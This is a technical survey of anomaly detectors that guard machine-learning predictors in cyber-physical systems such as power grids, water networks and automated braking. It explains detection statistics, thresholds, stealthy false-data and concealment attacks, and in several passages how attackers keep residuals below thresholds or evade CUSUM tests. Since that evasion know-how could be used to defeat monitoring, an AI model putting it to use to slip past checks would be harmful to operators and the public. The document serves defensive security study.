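# Anomaly Detectors as a Second Line of Defence for Machine-Learning Predictors in Cyber-Physical Systems, and Their Evasion

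## What does it mean to guard a predictor with an anomaly detector?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a car, that computers measure and control. Many such systems now act on the output of a predictor, a learned model that outputs a forecast, estimate or class. An attacker can make the predictor's output wrong by changing its input data, without touching any software. Engineers call this false data injection. An anomaly detector is a model of normal data that raises an alarm when incoming data differ too much from it. Operators can place one beside the predictor to catch false data before the system acts on them.

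This report uses an electricity operator as its running example. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and many generators cannot start or stop at short notice, so the operator decides a day ahead which of them to run. The operator bases this decision on a demand forecast, which a model computes from past demand, the calendar and weather forecasts. On the day, the operator divides the actual demand among the scheduled generators. If they cannot meet it, the operator cuts off some customers, which the industry calls load shedding.

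### The load-forecasting attacks of 2019

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) tests how far an outsider could move such a forecast. The researchers trained three neural networks on hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for the larger Swiss cities. Demand ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts. Their simulated attacker altered only the temperature forecasts, not the demand records, because operators mostly get temperature forecasts from outside services. The attacker solves an optimisation problem to find the temperatures that push the demand forecast as far as possible in one direction, without changing any temperature by more than a fixed amount.

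How the attacker solves this problem depends on what they know. A white-box attacker fully knows the models and thresholds, and can, for instance, calculate from the network's parameters which temperature to raise. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and must work indirectly. Chen and colleagues tried two black-box methods. In "learn and attack", the attacker trains a substitute network on historical data, uses it to work out false temperatures, and relies on the real network reacting in the same way. In "gradient estimation", the attacker can query the real forecaster, and changes one input at a time to see how the forecast moves.

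On clean data, the three networks had a mean error of 1.5 to 1.7 per cent. When the attacker could alter temperatures by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), the error rose to between 9.0 and 12.7 per cent under the learn-and-attack method, and to between 11.7 and 13.1 per cent under gradient estimation. A change of 1 °F moved one network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours.

Chen and colleagues then passed the forecasts to a simplified grid of seven generators, with no transmission lines and a reserve of 3 per cent. Forecasts that were too high made the operator run unneeded generators. On some days the extra cost was four or five times the cost of a normal hour, which was about 72,000 dollars. Forecasts that were too low did more damage. Over ten weeks of simulated operation, load shedding occurred on 27 per cent of days with learn and attack and on 31 per cent with gradient estimation.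 On more than 85 per cent of days the scheduled generators could not change their output as fast as demand changed. The seven generators had a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts, well above peak demand, but the operator had left too much of it switched off.

A follow-up the same year, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), put the transmission network back in and ran a standard 14-node test grid for 122 days. With clean forecasts, no load shedding occurred. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could alter temperatures by 5 °F (2.8 °C) caused load shedding on more than 100 of those days, and falsifying the forecast for a single node was enough on more than 40. Attackers who picked nodes at random also caused load shedding, but they needed more nodes.

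These are simulations, and some of their assumptions favour the attacker. In the learn-and-attack method, for example, the attacker had the same training data as the operator, and Chen and colleagues note that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. More important here, neither study ran a detector. The limit on temperature changes stood in for whatever checks an operator might have, so the results apply to an unguarded forecaster. Both papers end by recommending anomaly detection as a countermeasure.

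Newer forecasters have the same weakness. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies time-series large language models, which are large pre-trained forecasters that need few or no examples from the customer at hand. Attackers can degrade these models using only queries.

### Why one line of defence is not enough

The first defence is to keep attackers away from the data. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abshari and Sridhar, 2025) explains why the usual measures, such as firewalls, encryption and access control, leave gaps. Many sensors have too little computing power for standard encryption. Plants often cannot stop for an update, replacing old equipment is expensive and risky, and insiders already have legitimate access.

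Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, point out that new security features in industry have to work with devices that are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. An attacker with access to the local network can therefore usually read the traffic and send false sensor values. They think authenticating every sensor signal would eventually stop this at the level of the process, but would interfere somewhat with normal operation. It would not help against an attacker who breaks into the computer that runs the detector. The electricity operator has a further difficulty, because a valid signature on a weather forecast proves who sent it but not that the temperatures are right.

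The operator can also harden the predictor, typically by training it on attacked examples. Shi and colleagues object that this takes a lot of resources for large forecasters and that the hardened predictor may resist only the attacks used in training.

Guarding a predictor with an anomaly detector follows the old safety-engineering principle of defence in depth, which is that nobody should rely absolutely on any single layer of protection. The advantage of a detector as an extra layer is that it can work without any knowledge of how the attacker got in, because it checks only whether the data resemble normal data. It loses this advantage if the attacker can make false data look normal.

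### From sensor to controller

A sensor or a weather service produces a true value $y$. An attacker may add $a$ to it, so that the system receives $\tilde{y} = y + a$. The detector computes a single number from the received data, the detection statistic, and compares it with a threshold. If the statistic is at or below the threshold, the data go to the predictor, and a controller acts on the prediction, in the running case by scheduling generators. If the statistic is above the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the system begins recovery, which is whatever it does to handle suspect data.

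In the simplest design, a model of the system supplies an expected value for each reading, and the detector tests the difference between the reading and its expected value. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) gives this design as the general framework. The table defines the terms using an invented example. The operator receives a temperature forecast for Zurich, and the detector's model calculates the expected Zurich value from the forecasts for Basel and Lucerne.

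| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | Difference between the measured value and the value the detector's model expects | The forecast for Zurich is 20.5 °C and the model expects 20 °C, so the residual is 0.5 °C |
| Threshold | Value of the detection statistic above which the detector raises an alarm | The operator sets it at 3 °C |
| False alarm | Alarm on data that nobody has manipulated | A local storm really will cool Zurich by 4 °C, and the alarm goes off |
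| Recall | Share of attacked time steps that the detector flags | The attacker alters ten hourly values and the detector flags seven, so recall is 0.7 |
| Stealthy attack | Manipulation that keeps the detection statistic at or below the threshold | The attacker adds 2.2 °C to the 20.5 °C, the residual becomes 2.7 °C, and no alarm follows |

The 2.2 °C in the last row is the change that Chen and colleagues allowed in their main test. Whether a real detector would flag that change depends on how well its model predicts and where the operator has set the threshold.

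After an alarm, the controller still needs a value to act on, and recovery has to supply it. *Application-Aware Anomaly Detection of Sensor Measurements in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Laszka and Koutsoukos, 2018) takes the case of traffic signals, where the controller uses measured queue lengths to choose which vehicles get a green light and cannot stop because one sensor looks suspicious. In this design, a second model predicts each sensor's reading from neighbouring sensors, and when the reading and the prediction differ by more than the threshold, the controller receives the prediction instead. Both kinds of detection error therefore worsen the controller's input. After a false alarm, the system replaces a good reading with an estimate, and after a missed attack, it uses the false reading.

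Shi and colleagues keep the suspect data and repair them. Their system finds a similar clean stretch in the same customer's history, uses it to set how strongly to filter the incoming signal, and passes the filtered signal to the forecaster. If nothing in the history is similar enough, the system uses a persistence forecast, which carries recent demand forward. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average, within the 16-millisecond limit they take from an industry standard for control messages. Repair sometimes made the forecast worse, raising its error by more than 1 per cent in 2.1 per cent of repaired cases, or in 5.4 per cent without the similarity check.

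The right recovery also depends on what caused the alarm, which the alarm does not indicate. Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, give the example of a wind turbine whose gearbox bearing seems to be heating up. The turbine needs maintenance if the heat is real, but if an attacker has falsified the readings, the operator should isolate the channel and use an estimate. Ma and colleagues also constructed pairs of cases in which a faulty sensor and an attacker produced identical readings. Because the readings were identical, the two causes could be told apart no better than by chance. They recommend sending such cases to human review or looking for evidence outside the sensor data, such as maintenance records.

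### Two arrangements

The literature uses "detector" and "predictor" for two rather different constructions, and results about one do not automatically hold for the other.

In the running case, the detector is separate from the predictor it guards. Anand and Pappas (2026) built a system of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. Their forecaster uses the past 84 hours of one customer's electricity use to predict the next 12. They added an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers (here two) and rebuilds the input from them. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the rebuilding error can serve as the detection statistic. They set the threshold to give four or five false alarms a month. An attacker has to change the forecaster's output while keeping the autoencoder's error low. The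 damage is the prediction loss, a measure of the forecaster's errors.

The other construction has no separate forecaster, because the detector is itself made of predictors, one per sensor. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from a nuclear reactor whose controller heats or cools according to a temperature sensor. An attacker who controls that sensor and reports low temperatures can make the controller overheat the reactor. As a safeguard, they train for each sensor $s$ a model $f_s$ that predicts its reading $y_s$ from the readings of all the others, $y_{-s}$. The detector raises an alarm when the residual

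$$r_s = |f_s(y_{-s}) - y_s|$$

exceeds that sensor's threshold. The controller goes on using the sensor's reading, and the predictions serve only as a check. This makes the attacker's work harder in an interesting way. The false temperature is also an input to the models for pressure, flow and so on, so changing one sensor can make an untouched one look anomalous. The damage here is the gap between the reported and the true temperature, and no forecast comes into it.

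The two constructions also have different definitions of stealth. Ghafouri and colleagues require every residual to stay at or below its threshold. Anand and Pappas define a stealthy attack as one that does not raise the alarm rate above the usual false alarm rate. Their definition would allow an occasional alarm, but the attack they run stops before the statistic passes the threshold.

The distinction between the constructions is not sharp. Anand and Pappas also tried a detector that compares incoming demand with the forecaster's earlier prediction for that hour. The forecaster is then also part of the detector, and because it may have made those predictions from false data, an attacker can shift the prediction as well as the reading. In the traffic-signal design of Ghafouri and colleagues, the controller receives the per-sensor predictions after every alarm.

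### Two aims of attack

Attackers also use false data for different purposes. In the 2019 studies, the attacker aimed to cause a wrong prediction. The grid was healthy and the true temperatures were normal, but the attacker moved the temperatures as far from their true values as the limit allowed.

A concealment attack, by contrast, hides a problem that already exists in the physical process, often one the attacker caused. The true readings would set off the alarm, so the attacker replaces them with normal-looking ones. Erba and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that slowed nuclear centrifuges while feeding false sensor readings to the monitoring system. Power grids face the same threat. One of the attacks in the simulated grid data that Shi and colleagues use hides a disruption by replaying and interpolating earlier measurements.

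Erba and colleagues formalise the attacker's problem as taking a set of readings $x$ that the detector classifies as "under attack" and finding a change $\delta$ such that it classifies $x + \delta$ as "safe". Their black-box attacker is weaker than the one who queries the load forecaster, because sending trial inputs to a detector risks setting off the alarm. This attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, but can watch the plant's traffic.

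Recall is the natural measure of a concealment attack. In data from a water distribution system, changing 4 of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12, so it missed most of the anomalies. Recall is much less informative for an attack on a predictor, because it doesn't measure the harm done in the hours the detector misses. A detector could miss most of the altered hours with little harm if the demand forecast barely changed, or catch nearly all of them but miss the one evening when the altered forecast led the operator to leave a needed generator off.

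## How does a detector recognise a manipulated input?

A detector receives the false reading but not the true one, so it must estimate from other data what the reading should have been. Engineers can derive the model for this estimate from physical laws or fit it to recorded data (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*). Most designs use only records of normal operation because, as Erba and colleagues point out, examples of attacks are hard to collect without damaging the plant.

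### Expected values from other sensors and from the past

The reactor safeguard of Ghafouri and colleagues predicts each sensor from all the others. In its simplest version the prediction is a linear regression,

$$f_s(y_{-s}) = w_s^\top y_{-s} + b_s,$$

with weights $w_s$ and a constant $b_s$ fitted to normal data. In the running example, suppose the weights for Basel and Lucerne are 0.5 each and the constant is −0.5. Forecasts of 21 °C for Basel and 20 °C for Lucerne then give an expected 20 °C for Zurich. Ghafouri and colleagues also tried a neural network, and an ensemble that averages the network's prediction with the linear one. Whatever the model, this only works for sensors that are closely related to others. If a sensor has no close relatives, its residuals are large even on clean data, and the operator has to set a high threshold.

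A model can also use the past. The simplest kind, an autoregressive model, computes the next reading as a weighted sum of the last few. A state-space model also takes in the commands that the controller has sent, so if the controller has just opened an inlet valve, the model expects the tank level to rise. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the standard tool for this, the Kalman filter. It maintains an estimate $\hat{x}_k$ of the plant's internal state, moves the estimate forward with the known dynamics and commands, and corrects it slightly after each new reading. The residual is $r_k = \tilde{y}_k - C\hat{x}_k$, where $C$ translates the state into sensor readings. A plant with $m$ sensors has $m$ residuals at each step, and the chi-squared statistic combines them into one number:

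$$z_k = r_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} r_k.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation. It gives less weight to noisy sensors and accounts for correlated errors between sensors. Without an attack, $z_k$ averages $m$. If the noise is Gaussian, $z_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can calculate the false alarm rate of any threshold.

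Urbina and colleagues found that state-space models did better than autoregressive ones, and that models using correlations across both time and sensors did better than models without them. However, the correction step also feeds false readings into the next state estimate, so an attacker who changes the readings slowly can pull the expected values along with them.

### Reconstruction

Reconstruction detectors compress all the readings together and rebuild them. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with straight-line relations. The engineer scales every sensor to mean zero and variance one, finds the directions in which normal data vary most, and keeps only the first few. Let the columns of $B$ be the directions kept and $\Lambda$ the diagonal matrix of their variances. For a new set of scaled readings $y$, the rebuilt version is $BB^\top y$, and *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring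 Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) gives the two usual statistics, which are equivalent to

$$T^2 = y^\top B \Lambda^{-1} B^\top y, \qquad Q = \lVert y - BB^\top y \rVert^2.$$

$T^2$ measures how far the readings lie from their average along the retained directions. $Q$ is the squared reconstruction error. According to *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), $T^2$ follows variation within known operating bounds, and $Q$ responds to events that break the normal correlations.

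An example with two sensors shows why this matters for false data. Suppose the temperatures in Basel and Zurich have a correlation of 0.9. The detector keeps the direction "both warm or both cold", which has a variance of 1.9, and drops the difference between the cities, which has a variance of 0.1. On a hot day, when both cities are two standard deviations above average, $T^2$ is 4.2 and $Q$ is 0. Suppose an attacker then changes the readings so that Zurich is one standard deviation above average and Basel is one below. Neither reading is unusual by itself and $T^2$ is 0, but $Q$ is 2, twenty times its normal average. If the attacker instead raises both readings by the same number of standard deviations, $Q$ stays at 0.

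PCA monitoring is decades old and still in use. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant in which PCA monitors the process and language-model agents diagnose faults and propose remedies.

An autoencoder can also learn curved relations. In the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked, the network receives the last few time steps from all $n$ sensors and rebuilds the latest one. The detection statistic is the mean squared error,

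$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2.$$

Erba and colleagues ran the detector on BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network with 43 sensors, built for a detection competition. The threshold was the level that 0.5 per cent of the training data exceeded. With the error averaged over 45 minutes, the detector had a recall of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Regression predicts a sensor's value without using that sensor's own reading, but in reconstruction a false reading helps to determine its own expected value. This can make it harder for the operator to trace an alarm to the false reading. Suppose both cities are at their average and the attacker adds two standard deviations to Zurich's forecast. PCA reconstructs both cities as one standard deviation warmer than average. The residuals are equally large, so the operator cannot use them to identify which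 city's forecast is false.

### Judging one time step or many

Urbina and colleagues call a test stateless if it uses only the current residual and stateful if it carries a record forward from earlier steps. The best-known stateful test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts from $S_0 = 0$ and updates by

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b).$$

Here $z_k$ is any non-negative measure of the deviation, such as the absolute residual or the chi-squared statistic, and $b$ is a fixed bias. When $S_k$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero. The method goes back to Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s, which Page adapted to restart after every alarm.

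In the table below, an attacker starts raising the Zurich temperatures in the second hour. The stateless test uses the same 3 °C threshold as before. The CUSUM test uses the absolute residual, a bias of 1 and a threshold of 5.

| Hour | Residual (°C) | Stateless test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no alarm | max(0, 0 + 0.5 − 1) = 0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | no alarm | 0 + 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | no alarm | 1.7 + 2.4 − 1 = 3.1 |
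| 4 | 2.6 | no alarm | 3.1 + 2.6 − 1 = 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | no alarm | 4.7 + 2.5 − 1 = 6.2, alarm |

No single residual reaches 3 °C, but together they set off the alarm in the fourth attacked hour. Murguia and Ruths explain that the bias must be large enough to offset the average of $z_k$ on clean data. Otherwise the sum drifts upwards even without an attack until it causes a false alarm, however high the threshold. The bias also lets an attacker avoid detection by keeping every residual at 1 °C or less, because such residuals never add to the sum.

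The delay matters more in some systems than in others. An electricity operator receives a day-ahead weather forecast as a batch of hourly values, so it can run the test on the whole day's values before scheduling any generators. A moving car has to act on its inputs as they arrive, so it can't wait for a full batch to test.

Urbina and colleagues showed the benefit of a stateful test, which keeps a running record, over a stateless one in a room-sized water treatment plant. A pump there doses the water with acid, switching on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. The researchers set both tests to a false alarm probability of 0.01 and ran two attacks. When they faked a high pH reading to keep the pump running, both tests raised an alarm. Only the stateful test caught the other attack, in which the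 pump ignored the command to switch off but reported that it was off. Most of the earlier work they surveyed had used stateless tests.

### Conformal detection

None of these statistics has an obvious threshold, because a reconstruction error of 0.03 means nothing by itself. Conformal anomaly detection converts such numbers into probabilities. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains the procedure step by step.

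The method starts with a nonconformity score, which can be any number that is larger for more unusual data, such as a residual or a reconstruction error. The engineer then splits the normal data in two, fits the model on one part and computes scores on the other, called the calibration set. Scores computed on the training data would be too low for a fair comparison, because a model fits the data it was trained on unusually well.

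When a new observation arrives, its score $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ is compared with the $n$ calibration scores $\alpha_i$ to give a p-value:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{n + 1}.$$

Suppose the operator has 99 calibration residuals for Zurich and three of them are at least 2.7 °C. A new residual of 2.7 °C then has a p-value of 4/100, or 0.04. If the operator raises an alarm whenever $p$ is at most 0.05, the false alarm probability is at most 5 per cent per observation. With hourly data, that allows more than one false alarm a day. An alarm limit of 0.01 cuts this to about one every four days, but the attack in the example would then go undetected. The added ones in the formula keep $p$ above zero, and with 99 calibration scores its minimum is 0.01.

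A martingale combines a series of p-values, much as CUSUM combines residuals. It resembles a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the data are not normal. Each p-value multiplies the stake by $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$, where $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. On normal data the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler has no expected gain. Small p-values make the stake grow. As nobody knows in advance which $\epsilon$ would win most, a common version averages over all of them:

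$$M = \int_0^1 \epsilon^N \,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon.$$

A single p-value of 0.04 gives $M = 2$, which is weak evidence. Five in a row give $M = 67$, whereas five p-values of 0.5 give 0.3. Finally, the detector raises an alarm when $M$ passes a threshold. For a true martingale, Ville's inequality limits the chance of $M$ ever reaching 100 on normal data to 1 per cent.

These guarantees rest on exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the normal observations carries no information. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that time series usually violate this. For example, a detector calibrated in summer may flag an ordinary January as anomalous. The martingale also needs each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes. The paper has no proof of this when every test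 reuses the same calibration set, so it treats its false alarm rates as measurements rather than proven bounds. *OT-DETECT* (2026), a detector for cyber-physical systems, has a proven bound on the chance of any false alarm, but only over a period fixed in advance.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only false alarms, not missed attacks. *ConfGuard* (2026), for example, monitors language-model agents that plan machine maintenance. If its underlying regression model is poor, the expected false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit, but the monitor catches fewer manipulations.

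### A braking system that checks its own distance estimate

The detectors described so far examine only the input data. An attacker chooses small input changes that have a large effect on the predictor's output, so the output might also help reveal the manipulation. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses this idea in a detector for an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

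The car approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images 20 times a second, and a controller uses the estimate and the car's speed to choose the braking force. The controller was trained to stop the car 1 to 3 metres short of the vehicle. In one normal run, the car stopped after 7 seconds, 1.83 metres short.

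Cai and colleagues trained the distance estimator and the detector as a single network on 8,160 images with varied distances, speeds and rainfall. Its average distance error on test images was 0.40 metres. The detector part is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a probability distribution over a short code $z$, not into one fixed code. Drawing several codes from this distribution and decoding them gives several slightly different reconstructions. An ordinary variational autoencoder pulls all its codes towards the same region. Here the region depends on the estimated distance $c$. Training maximises

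$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(c|x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|c)\big)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term ties the distance estimate to the true distance and the middle one rewards accurate reconstruction. The last term pulls the code for each image into the region that belongs to its estimated distance, so that images of near cars and far cars end up in different places.

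A false distance estimate leads to a bad reconstruction. If an attacker slightly alters an image of a car 10 metres ahead so that the network estimates a large distance, its code falls in the region for distant cars, and the decoder produces a picture of a distant car. The input still shows a near car that fills much of the frame, so the squared difference between the two pictures is large.

The detector draws $N$ reconstructions of each frame and uses the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ of each as a nonconformity score. It converts the $N$ scores to p-values, combines them in the martingale above, and feeds the martingale's logarithm into a CUSUM test, which raises the alarm. Because all $N$ reconstructions come from one image, a harmless image that is hard to reconstruct makes all $N$ p-values small. Ville's inequality therefore gives no reliable bound here, and the CUSUM settings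 have to be chosen by experiment.

The attack used the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step technique that shifts the pixels slightly in whichever direction moves the output towards a target, here a distance of 100 metres. Attacks began at a random frame between 20 and 60. In the episode that Cai and colleagues show in detail, the distance error grew to almost 20 metres and the car crashed.

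They then ran 100 normal and 100 attacked episodes with each of six settings. No setting produced a false alarm or missed an attack. The average delay between the start of the attack and the alarm ranged from 1 to 9 frames, or 0.05 to 0.45 seconds.

These results are good but limited. If the other normal runs were about as long as the 7-second one, 100 of them add up to about twelve minutes of driving, far too little to estimate how often false alarms would occur in a month. At its initial speed, the car travels about 12 metres during the 9-frame delay. Each simulation stopped at the alarm, so the experiment did not test whether the car could still brake in time. With $N = 20$, the value used in the setting with the 9-frame delay, the detector took 76 milliseconds per frame on the test hardware, which is too slow because a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. The smaller values of $N$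 were fast enough.

The larger limitation is that the attack changed the pixels to falsify the distance but was not designed to evade the detector by keeping the reconstruction error low. Cai and colleagues left the search for undetectable examples, and for attacks that would be physically possible on a road, to future work.

In a sequel, *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos studied dataset shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training and no attacker is involved. They tested three kinds of shift: heavier rain than in training, distances between 15 and 45 metres that the training data lacked, and cars of twice the normal size. For the first two, they ran 50 shifted episodes per setting. They also tried a second score, which weights each pixel's reconstruction error by how much that pixel contributed to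 the distance estimate.

Both scores caught every episode with heavy rain or oversized cars. In episodes with missing distances, the original score missed 11 to 14 of 50 and the weighted score missed only 2 or 3. The weighted score also raised false alarms in 3 or 4 of 50 normal episodes, while the original raised none. Since both scores used the same CUSUM settings, some of this difference may come from a more sensitive alarm.

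Cai and colleagues concede that using the output, the idea behind the whole design, brought no significant improvement over methods that use only the input. The explanation of why a false distance spoils the reconstruction may well be right, but neither study shows that an ordinary autoencoder would have done worse.

### What the detectors of 2026 add

*Unsupervised cyber-physical intrusion detection and localization in water distribution systems* (2026) combines older methods by feeding an autoencoder's residuals into a multivariate CUSUM test. It also adds data from the communication network and the supervisory computers to the sensor readings. On a newer version of BATADAL, the detector caught 23 of 25 attacks with no false alarms and an average delay of 14 minutes.

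Other designs bring back physical models in the form of a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant. This helps against replay, in which an attacker substitutes old, genuine readings for the current ones. *A digital twin and deep-learning ensemble for cyber attack detection* relies on the mismatch between replayed readings, which look normal, and the controller's current commands. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) adds a language model that interprets the twin's output during operation and is required to answer in a fixed format. The paper reports that the system detected every attack in its tests.

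In November 2026, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, used a language model only to design the detector. Engineers have long known that physical checks work well, for example that a tank's level must change by inflow minus outflow, but somebody has to write and tune them for every plant. PIA, for "physics-informed agents", gives that job to a language-model agent. The agent receives a description of the plant and a set of tools for testing ideas on normal data, and never sees an attack. Each check it writes has the form

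$$r_{k,t} = g_k(x_{\le t}) - \theta_k^\top \begin{bmatrix} h_k(x_{\le t}) \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The agent chooses the expressions $g_k$ and $h_k$, such as the change in a tank's level and the flows into and out of it. Ordinary least squares then fits the constants $\theta_k$, which account for unknowns such as the width of the tank. This is again a linear regression, but the agent picked its quantities for physical reasons.

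One tool fits a proposed check on part of the normal data, tests it on another part, and returns the false alarm rate and the share of made-up manipulations that the check catches. Another tool assembles the full set of checks and lists any sensors that none of them covers. The agent revises its checks and submits between 4 and 24 of them. The software scales each one so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour, and the detection statistic is the largest scaled value at each time step. The language model takes no part after that.

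Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested PIA on the original BATADAL data with two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and compared it with six existing detectors. The table gives the results on the seven test attacks for PIA and the two reconstruction detectors described above. Precision is the share of flagged time steps that were under attack, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

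| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA ($T^2$ and $Q$) | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.504 |
| Autoencoder | 0.880 | 0.329 | 0.478 |
| PIA with Sonnet 5.5 | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.731 |
| PIA with Opus 5.5 | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.878 |

PIA has a large advantage over PCA, the strongest of the six older detectors, and nearly all of it is in recall. In four of the seven attacks, the attackers replayed or shifted readings to hide what they were doing. The older detectors usually caught the start of these attacks but then stopped flagging them, and none flagged more than 36 per cent of any one attack. PIA with Opus flagged between 82 and 99 per cent of each. It also named the right component for every attack it detected.

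Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of normal variation. A moderate false offset is small compared with the swings that daily demand and pump switching cause in a water network, but large compared with the variation in a nearly constant relation, such as the agreement between two pressures on one pipe. The formulas support this explanation. PCA's $Q$ adds up the squared errors of all 43 signals, so ordinary errors in the other signals can hide a break in one tight relation. PIA measures each relation against its own normal range and takes the largest value.

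Testing on data mattered more than the plant description. F1 fell by 0.28 for Opus and 0.22 for Sonnet when the agents had the description but no tools, which left Sonnet about level with PCA. Both models scored above 0.84 with tools and only anonymous signal names, and Sonnet did better than it had with the full description. The anonymous test also makes it less likely that the models were simply recalling work published on BATADAL since the competition. An Opus session took about three minutes, and the finished detector scored three months of data in 33 milliseconds.

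Every detector failed on one attack, which altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller while the level reported to the operators stayed within its normal band. PIA with Opus flagged only 19 per cent of that attack, slightly less than PCA.

The BATADAL attacks are also nearly a decade older than PIA, so nobody designed them to evade its checks. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues did not try an attack that does, but they argue that to stay hidden, an attacker would have to forge every reading in each violated relation and, because the checks overlap, readings well beyond the attacked component.

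## How does the alarm threshold trade detection against prediction loss?

Lowering the threshold makes a detector catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. How much either mistake harms the predictions depends on what the system does with the data afterwards. With automatic recovery, the system replaces each flagged reading with an estimate, so a false alarm leaves the predictor with an estimate instead of a correct reading, and a miss leaves it with a false reading. False alarms do little harm if the estimates are almost as good as the readings, and misses do little harm if the predictor barely reacts to the reading in question. An operator therefore can't choose the right threshold from detection accuracy alone.

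### A worked example

Suppose the electricity operator measures prediction loss as the squared error of the demand forecast, in units that make the average 1 on clean data. After recovery the average is 4, because the forecaster then works with estimated temperatures. On an undetected attack it is 25. Let $q$ be the share of hours that attackers alter, $\alpha$ the false alarm rate and $\beta$ the miss rate, which is one minus recall. The mean loss is

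$$L = (1-q)\big[(1-\alpha)\cdot 1 + \alpha\cdot 4\big] + q\big[(1-\beta)\cdot 4 + \beta\cdot 25\big].$$

The operator can choose between two settings. Setting A has a low threshold, with 5 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent misses. Setting B has a higher one, with 1 per cent false alarms and 40 per cent misses.

| Setting | Mean loss, attacks on 1% of hours | Mean loss, attacks on 10% of hours |
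|---|---|---|
| A (low threshold) | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| B (high threshold) | 1.14 | 2.17 |
| No detector | 1.24 | 3.40 |

Setting A is better than setting B when attackers alter more than about 1.9 per cent of hours. Below that, B is better because A's extra false alarms do more harm than its extra detections prevent. Below about 0.24 per cent, the operator would do best with no detector.

Each false alarm adds 3 to the loss and each miss adds 21, so it is worth accepting up to seven false alarms to avoid one miss. If the operator could calculate the probability of an attack from the data, the best rule would be to raise an alarm whenever that probability exceeds one in eight.

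Choosing by accuracy, the share of hours that the detector classifies correctly, would lead to the wrong choice in both columns. With attacks on 1 per cent of hours, accuracy is 95 per cent for A, 98.6 per cent for B and 99 per cent with no detector. With attacks on 10 per cent of hours, B is slightly more accurate than A, but B's loss is almost a third higher.

The better setting happens to have the higher F1 score in both columns, but F1 does not account for the losses. If an undetected attack caused a loss of 100 instead of 25, A would be the better setting even with attacks in 1 per cent of hours, with a loss of 1.27 against 1.44 for B. The F1 scores would stay at 0.26 for A and 0.46 for B. Engineers still choose thresholds by F1 score. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), for example, tests an autoencoder as a detector for cyber-physical systems and uses the threshold with the highest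 F1 score on validation data.

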